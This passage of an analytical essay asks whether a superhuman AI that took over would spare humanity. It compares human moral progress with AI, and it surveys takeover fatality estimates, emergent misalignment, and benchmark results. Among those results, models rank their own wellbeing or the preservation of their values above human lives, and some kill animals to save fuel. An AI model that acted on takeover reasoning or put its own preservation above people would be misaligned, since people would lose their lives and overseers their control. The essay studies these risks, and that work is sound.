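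Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another, so an AI with some human values would not simply give those values a small share of the universe. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise alter the people. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. They offer these as illustrations, and expect that an AI would not come even that close to sharing human values.

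In *Ant Aligned Humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates the same difficulty with another analogy, in which ants can somehow shape human beings to serve the ants' interests. People can do things that no ant could imagine, and the ants' concepts would fit those things badly. People trying to specify how a superhuman AI should treat them would have the same problem.

Soares seems right that caring a little about people doesn't ensure them a good life, and the earlier history supports him. Abolitionists sincerely wanted to help enslaved people but rarely asked them what they wanted. But a little care is more likely to secure survival than a good life. Most of the AIs in his examples would have noticed that people want to stay alive, and many of their schemes start by keeping people alive.

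### The price of sunlight

Some people who favour rapid AI development think that people will survive because the solar system is so large that an AI won't need the Earth. Yudkowsky replied to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and considers leaving a gap so that light can still reach the Earth. The share of sunlight it would give up is

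(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² = (6,371 km ÷ 299.2 million km)²

which is about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, was about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would need to want to.

Gains from trade would not guarantee that a superhuman AI left people the light they need, even if they could offer work in return. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country, Freedonia, needs 26 hours of labour to make its own hot dogs and buns, but 25 if it trades with Sylvania. Trade therefore saves Freedonia one hour compared with leaving Sylvania alone. If seizing Sylvania's land would save ten hours, Freedonia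 would gain more by seizing it. People's work might also be worth less than the light they need, just as horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but often not well enough to justify the cost of feeding them.

Yudkowsky's reply is sound against anyone who relies on the size of the solar system, but it doesn't answer Christiano. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his point is narrow, and that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. Christiano agrees that an AI would need a motive and argues that it would probably have one. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of random goals until his money ran out, he would be very unlikely to fund any particular one, because there are far more than two or three billion possible goals. But people would not be a random goal for an AI that they had made and trained. It would know a great deal about them,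 though that doesn't imply it would wish them well.

Lost sunlight may also be a smaller loss to the AI than delay. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says he thinks keeping people physically alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. But an AI with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans and destroyed the rest of life on Earth. Preserving the Earth as well would use more resources, though Greenblatt thinks probably still less than a billionth.

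These estimates assume the AI is patient. If it valued anything it got a year later 1 per cent less, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hopes to achieve by about one part in 1,200. Caring enough about people to give up a millionth of its resources for them would then be far too little to make it accept the delay. The reduction would be as small as a billionth only if the yearly discount were about a millionth of 1 per cent. Greenblatt recognises that impatience could be fatal to people, but thinks an impatient AI would also be less interested in taking over and readier to make deals.

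An AI with a weak preference for people's welfare also wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that gives each human death a value of −1, a star that it uses itself +1,000, and a star that people use +10. It would lose 8 billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid that. But it would never give people an extra star, because it values a star more when it uses it itself. If each death counted for a ten-millionth as much, the AI would lose only 800 points by killing everyone, so it would take the Sun.

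### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that if AIs took over against their developers' intentions, about half of the people then alive would die, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He counts changing someone beyond recognition without their consent as death. He attributes the chance of extinction to three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
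|---|---|
| Industrial growth destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| AIs kill people in order to take or keep power | 5% |
| AIs actively want people dead or altered | 4% |

He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. This estimate includes incentives created by others as well as kindness. For example, aliens who valued human survival might offer the AIs something in return for it, or an AI might spare people in case someone was testing it in a simulation. In such cases people would depend on the bargaining power of a third party, much as disabled children have depended on parents who could vote.

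The reader with the invented star values put the chance of even a little care at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Most of that came from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1 per cent from the AI's own preferences. He thought if training had succeeded well enough to make an AI care about people in the right way, there would probably have been no takeover. The gap between 85 and 15 per cent is very large for two people who accept the same basic argument, and neither has much evidence for his number.

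Levin disagreed with Greenblatt in a different way in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026). He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with less chance of anything in between. He argues that people would fight back, so industrial growth could kill them as a side effect only if they had lost all power almost at once.

Christiano, too, ranked indifference low among the dangers. He thought AIs were more likely to kill people while fighting one another, while they were still weak enough for people to threaten them, or because they had some other plan for the Earth. A small amount of kindness would do little to prevent such deaths, which is partly why his estimate was as high as 50 per cent.

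The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book allows for no such range. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, argues that it proves a fair bit less than it claims. That criticism seems fair about human survival. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the survival of some happy people a narrow and unlikely outcome, but they support this mostly by describing ways that caring could go wrong, and the number of ways they can think of doesn't show how likely each one is.

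### Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

A more hopeful argument, which doesn't depend on traces of kindness, starts from Singer's view that reasoning widens moral concern. If he is right, an AI that reasons much better than people might also be much more moral, and it would know why it shouldn't kill everyone by the time it was strong enough to do so.

Hendrycks, in a 2023 paper, argues that this hope depends on three premises:

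- Moral claims are true or false, and reasoning can discover which.
- The true ones are good for human beings if AIs apply them.
- AIs that know what is moral will act on it.

He thinks any of them could be true, but that it would be foolish to rely on all three. Suppose, for illustration, that the first has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and that each of the others has the same chance if those before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

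On the first premise, Hendrycks says only that the philosophical arguments for moral truth are not decisive. Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values isn't decisive either.

An AI that became a utilitarian might conclude that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same resources. One that followed Kant would not kill or deceive people, but might do little to help them live well. One that followed Rawls might leave people out of the agreement, just as people imagining themselves behind the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they might be cows. If Gauthier's theory of morality as mutual advantage is correct, an AI with perfect moral knowledge would know that it owed people nothing.

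Some people would accept AI replacing humanity. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. They reply that they too would welcome strange new minds that flourished alongside people. But they think most possible minds have no interest in a universe with many kinds of beings, so a future designed by an AI with such a mind might contain nobody whose life was worth having.

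The third premise looks the weakest. Hendrycks observes that people often know what is right and do something else because it suits them. Little in the history suggests that intelligence changes this. John Newton understood the slave trade well while he was profiting from it, and the doctors who chose patients for the gas chambers in Aktion T4 were highly educated. Abolitionists succeeded by making people listen to arguments and testimony they had been able to ignore, and nobody could make a superhuman AI listen.

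Yudkowsky and Soares go further and accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected that anyone who really believes this in practice can't regard education as a way to make people better. But someone can believe both, because education may improve people by drawing on sympathy they already have. A mind without any sympathy might learn the same facts and be unmoved.

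Il Foglio's *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026) suggests that an AI could acquire morals by imitation instead of reasoning. The Italian newspaper's essay draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They begin by wanting praise and come to want to deserve it. A language model might pick up moral habits in a similar way, by learning from human writing and then from people's reactions to its answers.

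The essay describes where the comparison fails. Training on human approval teaches a system to win praise, which it could also do by deceiving people. Smith's spectator depends on sympathy, and people can imagine someone else's pain because they have felt their own. According to Il Foglio, machines have felt neither pleasure nor pain, and so have the grammar of morality without the motive. The essay still calls it reasonable to expect systems that learn to speak by imitating people to imitate their conduct too, though it says nobody can prove this. Imitation alone would not determine how such a system treats the weak, since people have both protected hens and caged them.

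## How human moral change differs from the case of a superhuman AI

People would have almost no power over a superhuman AI, just as hens and captives on the African coast had almost none over the people who protected them. The cases differ in other ways, some of which make moral concern from the AI more likely and others less likely. Today's AI models provide some evidence about a few of these differences, though every current model still depends on people.

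### Allies among the powerful

Nearly every powerless group that gained protection had allies who belonged to the powerful group. Thomas Clarkson, who campaigned against the slave trade, was British. Richard Martin, who campaigned against cruelty to animals, sat in Parliament, and the parents who sued Pennsylvania over their disabled children's schooling could vote there. Because of allies like these, the treatment of the powerless became a dispute among people who had the power to bargain with each other. The Dissenters got naval patrols to protect Africans from the slave trade because politicians needed their votes.

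People facing a superhuman AI would have human allies, but none with any power over it, so they would need allies among AIs. If several superhuman AIs existed and one of them cared about people, it might bargain with the others on people's behalf. If there were only one AI, or a million copies with the same preferences, there would be no dissenting AI to do this. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the stated preferences of 23 AI models and found that more capable models had more similar preferences, which they suspect is because developers train them on much of the same text. This similarity would make dissenters rarer, although people wouldn't need dissenters if the shared preferences included concern for people.

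### Kinship, empathy and dependence

Every adult was once a helpless baby whom somebody fed, and most people love someone who is helpless now or will be. An AI has never been hungry and has no children, so it lacks these personal reasons to care about the powerless.

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks this matters less than it seems to. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton 2020) describes how babies learn about other people. Because the adults around a baby are the most important part of its surroundings, it has to learn to predict them. By nine months it can tell from people's behaviour what they are trying to do, and it gradually comes to see that their wants and beliefs differ from its own. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes harm. Railton suggests that an AI could learn something similar by observing how people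 treat one another, much as language models learn grammar without being taught the rules. It would need to work out what others want and give those wants some weight, but it would not need to feel what they feel.

Someone can understand what people want without caring whether they get it, as a good fraudster does. Railton answers that moral sensitivity may be so closely connected with general intelligence that one can't easily remove it without damaging the rest. Psychopaths, for example, tend to have trouble controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. He accepts that "Machiavellian" people can be clever and successful, but thinks they exploit communities of trust that they could not have built. Self-driving cars would likewise learn faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

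The cars gain by pooling data because each has some to contribute. Such mutual benefit is a good reason to expect cooperation among AIs, and between AIs and people while people are still useful. But it gives a superhuman AI no more reason to care about people than it gives Gauthier's contractors to care about Sesha. A child's affection for her parents usually outlasts her need for them, but nobody knows whether an AI that behaved well while people controlled it would continue to do so afterwards.

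### Correction and irreversible mistakes

Some people were able to correct those who tried to help them. Freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm for themselves, regardless of what abolitionists had expected. Disabled people helped draft the UN convention on their rights. Hens can't correct the people who try to help them, and people under a superhuman AI would be in the same position. If it misunderstood what was good for them, they could complain, but they couldn't make it act on their complaints.

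Human societies have also had time to correct themselves. France restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. American states sterilised people for decades and then stopped. The victims never got back what they had lost, but later generations benefited from the change. If an AI killed everyone or altered people beyond recognition, nobody would be left to benefit from a later correction.

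Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that in any decade a protected group has a 10 per cent chance of losing its protection, and an unprotected group has a 50 per cent chance of regaining it. In the long run, the group is protected 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent, of the time. If lost protection never returns, the chance that the group still has it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, after a century and about half a per cent after five centuries. The risk that the strong will lapse in any given decade is the same in both cases, so a history of progress with frequent relapses, like the human one, is encouraging only for groups that can survive the relapses.

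Human protections for the powerless often fail because a government changes or a generation forgets. An AI's moral concern might lapse much less often, since an AI might keep the same preferences for a very long time. This would be good for people if the AI cared about them at the start and disastrous if it didn't.

### Competition among AIs

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AIs, because companies and armies will give more power to systems that get results, and scruples get in the way. Something similar happened in the sugar trade, where competing slave economies outgrew the British West Indies after Britain banned its slave trade. Britain could afford this because it had many other sources of income. A British planter whose only business was sugar could not have refused to buy slaves for long while his competitors still bought them.

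How far competition punishes care depends on how expensive the care is. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and each can double them every year by reinvesting everything. One spends 1 per cent of each year's gain on people, so it grows by 99 per cent a year instead of 100. After a century it has

(1.99 ÷ 2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

times as much as its rival. If it spent only a millionth of each year's gain, it would fall behind by about 0.005 per cent over the same century. Competition of this kind would hardly affect the very small amounts of kindness that Christiano and Soares argued about.

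Delay is more serious. If sparing people delayed the caring AI by one month at the start, it would be about 6 per cent smaller than its rival at every later date. That would make little difference in a peaceful market, but it could decide a war or a race to claim territory that the loser can never get back. An AI that expected such a race might not risk the delay, even if it cared about people a good deal.

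Some writers hope that competition among AIs would protect people instead. They imagine many AIs with different goals checking one another, as the branches of the American government are supposed to, and maintaining a system of voluntary exchange that people could join. A critic replied that voluntary exchange has been very good for humans but not for orangutans, who can't take part in it. The reply seems fair, because a balance of power among the strong can stop any one of them from taking everything, but they could still agree to divide up what belongs to the weak.

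### Being able to explain what one wants

People who expect a superhuman AI to ignore humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thinks they have misunderstood why, since ants could do a lot of useful work, such as clearing blocked pipes, chasing pests off crops and cleaning hard-to-reach places. Food for a colony of a million ants would cost about $3 a day. Grace guesses that for $5 such a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which is less than a human cleaner would charge. People can't force ants to do this work, since they can only kill them and take their dirt.

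On her account, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would offer in return. Ants may also be unable to remember a bargain long enough to keep it. Even a simple deal, in which the ants leave the kitchen and find a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. An AI will be able to talk to people, so the communication problem that prevents trade with ants would not apply.

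Grace also notes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas people may be worse off because there may come a time when an AI can do everything they can do better. One reply to her listed what trade with ants would require: easy communication, ants that keep their promises, work they can do reliably, and no technology that does the same work for less. A superhuman AI would have such technology. Another reply pointed to dogs, which understand rewards and instructions fairly well. People bred them from wolves to want to please, without negotiating terms. Communication therefore helps people bargain only while they have something to offer, and by definition they have nothing to offer a superhuman AI.

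The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks relations between stronger and weaker human groups are a better guide to the future than relations between humans and animals, because animals cannot negotiate, make promises or take part in legal institutions. Large countries often trade with small ones instead of invading them, and large companies hire poor workers instead of enslaving them. Barnett attributes this more to laws and incentives than to moral feelings, and he hopes a single system of property rights could keep the peace between people and AIs.

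A critic objected that slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and that newborns receive care though they cannot speak. Barnett replied that communication only makes peaceful dealing possible, and that whether it happens depends on institutions. But institutions that support peaceful dealing last because enough powerful parties benefit from them or believe in them. Barnett's argument is most persuasive for the period when AIs are powerful but still need people, and much less persuasive for a superhuman AI.

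Even without bargaining power, people can also use communication to tell someone who already cares about them what to do. Jonathan Birch and his colleagues had to review hundreds of studies to judge whether octopuses and crabs can feel pain, whereas people can say that something hurts. A kind AI would therefore be less likely to harm people through ignorance of what they want.

There are limits to what people could explain to an AI. In Conitzer's analogy of humans who serve ants, a fungus starts killing the colonies. The humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. In one version, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the nest but can't use a fungicide, and the colonies collapse. In another, they may do what the ants would want if the ants understood everything, and a council of humans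 argues about whether ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light. People could at least easily tell an AI that they want to live.

### Starting inside the moral circle

Abolitionists and animal campaigners had to persuade the powerful to care about beings they had ignored. AI developers start from a better position. Their models learn from human writing, most of which takes for granted that people matter, and the developers then train the models to help people.

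Tests of bias against animals show how strongly models have absorbed this. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models dilemmas in which two boats are sinking and only one can be saved. The models nearly always saved one person rather than dogs or pigs, even when the other boat held 100 animals. They favoured humans more strongly than American adults had in an earlier study, and far more strongly than children.

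The same researchers gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong. They condemned fur more often than meat, as many people in Western countries do. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical. If reasoning ability widened moral concern by itself, as Singer's argument might suggest, the more capable models should have been at least somewhat more critical.

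The results of another of their tests are less reassuring for people. The researchers told the models that a human and a chimpanzee were both dying, that there was medicine for only one, and that both could suffer equally. They described each patient as having high or low cognitive capacity. In an earlier study, human participants had favoured the human regardless of capacity. All seven models were indifferent when the two had equal capacities, and five preferred to save the chimpanzee when it was the more capable.

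Someone who dislikes prejudice between species may welcome that result. But a superhuman AI would be more capable than any human, so if it valued lives by cognitive capacity, it would value people's lives less than those of other AIs. Jotautaitė and colleagues only tentatively interpret the models' choices as based on cognitive capacity. Capacity was the main difference between the patients in these questions, and the models might have given just as much weight to an irrelevant detail if the questions had emphasised that instead.

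### How models trade off lives

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how much models value different outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the formula

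probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

fitted the answers as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two values into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and the values differ by 1.41, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Their preferences were also seldom circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, under 1 per cent of the sets of three that the researchers checked were circular.

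To compare lives, they varied the number of people affected, *N*, and fitted a curve for each group:

value = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If two groups have the same *a*, one life in the first group is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These ratios sound more precise than they are. If *a* is 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of *b* gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and a gap of 4.6 gives 100 to 1. The exponential turns fairly modest differences in how often a model picks one answer into very large differences in the apparent worth of a life.

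In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented the same choices either neutrally or within one of four writing tasks (a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script). For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but choices about human life and an AI's own preservation were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to its own values above preventing one death there when it was working on a school essay, but it did so for none of them in the neutral setting.

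A model writing a school essay may be predicting what a pupil would write, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate such predictions from changes in the model's own preferences. Either way, GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio is better read as a result from one kind of question than as a fixed exchange rate. The broad order of preferences matters more to the question of survival, and the two studies mostly agree that models rank saving lives above gaining money. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to reject outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force, although a few capable models did not.

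### Whether a low price is enough

A superhuman AI might have to give up very little to spare people, which is one of the main reasons to hope that it would. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested how nine models behave when sparing an animal takes little fuel. Each model directed two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no fuel penalty or go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel out of about 200. No tractor ever ran out of fuel. Hitting a rock used up 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they could work the controls.

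In one version of the instructions, the team's score depended partly on whether the driver behaved as a moral agent, though the instructions did not link this to animals. Of the six models that reasoned before answering, five killed fewer than 6 per cent of the animals they met. When the researchers removed the references to morality, all six killed more than 84 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals under the moral instructions and still brought in the most corn.

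The models therefore needed a reason to spare animals even when doing so required little sacrifice, and in this test most of that reason came from the instructions. Even the instructions were easily outweighed. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 3 to 18 per cent. Every model also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they spared some animals out of concern for the farmer's property.

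In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who did not mention animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the worst two 19 per cent. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about animals, the models' rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a low score may reflect eagerness to give customers what they asked for as much as indifference to animals.

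Both tests are about animals, and models trained to help people would probably try harder to avoid running over a person. The tests are better evidence about how a model treats beings that its instructions don't tell it to consider. A superhuman AI that had stopped following people's instructions might come to regard people in the same way, and nobody could then change that by adding a line about morality to its instructions.

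### Narrow training with broad effects

The good start that training provides may also be easy to undo. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were hostile on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of character would slip flaws into someone's code.

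The 2026 paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that existed before the extra training. Removing that pattern throughout the training cut the rate of bad answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model without that training produced bad answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. On this account, a helpful model already contains the pattern that can make it behave like a hostile one.

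Other results make the problem look more manageable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave, so stopping the training early prevented most of the misbehaviour and kept over 90 per cent of what they had learned. However, larger models were affected more severely, which weakens the hope that greater capability will make good conduct more secure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about the cause and about how well the usual tests measure the effect.

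The British public could also change its mind about slavery, but no one could have changed it by making the public practise one dishonest task. For now, developers can notice a change like this in an AI and reverse it. But if a superhuman AI kept learning after people had lost control of it, a small change in what it was learning might change how it treated them, and they could not retrain it.

### What answers show about conduct

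Much of this evidence consists of answers to questions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well 12 models (counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately) could predict their own behaviour. They asked each model how often it would do such things as lie under pressure, cheat to get a higher score or abandon a correct answer when a user objects, then compared its predictions with what it did in nine sets of tests.

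The correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller ones did. Models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

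A model's answers can therefore show what it has learned about right and wrong and about how an AI assistant is expected to act. They can also show whether its stated preferences are consistent, and whether they change when the wording or the task changes. But they are poor evidence of what the model will do when honesty or kindness conflicts with a goal. Historians have the same difficulty when they try to infer from petitions against the slave trade how the signers would have acted in such a conflict.

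Watching a model act is better than asking it, but its behavior in one situation may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Blandfort and Pawar also tried to predict the test results from the same models' behavior in new but similar scenarios, and the correlation was only 0.14. A superhuman AI's situation would differ from any test much more than those scenarios did. Every model in these studies was working for people who could switch it off, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it knew that nobody could.

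### The differences compared

The strongest reason not to rely on the human record is that a single failure with a superhuman AI would be decisive, because no one could correct it afterwards. The best reason for hope is that AI is trained on human writing, though the tests suggest that the effects of this depend a good deal on instructions and later training.

| Difference from the human cases | Effect on the chance that a superhuman AI protects people | Main evidence |
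|---|---|---|
| The weak had allies among the strong | Lowers it, unless some AIs take people's side | Dissenters and parents had votes; Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models have similar preferences |
| Human concern grew from kinship, empathy and dependence | Lowers it by an uncertain amount | Railton thinks AIs could learn moral sensitivity without feelings, but predicting people is not caring about them |
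| Some of the weak could correct their protectors | Lowers it | Freed people and disabled campaigners changed what others did for them; hens could not |
| An AI's mistake may be permanent | Lowers it, unless the AI cares about people from the start | Slavery and forced sterilisation ended after long relapses; extinction would not |
| AIs may compete with one another | Lowers it if care causes delay; matters little if care is only a tiny expense | Slave economies outgrew the British West Indies; the rest is calculation |
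| AI models learn from human writing and train to help people | Raises it, but not securely | Jotautaitė and colleagues found a strong preference for saving humans; narrow training can change conduct broadly |
| People can explain what they want | Raises it if the AI already cares; adds no lasting bargaining power | Grace on ants and Barnett on institutions; Conitzer on what the weak cannot explain |
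| Sparing people may cost very little | Raises it only if the AI has some motive to spare them | Models in the tractor test killed most animals at a trivial saving unless the instructions mentioned morality |
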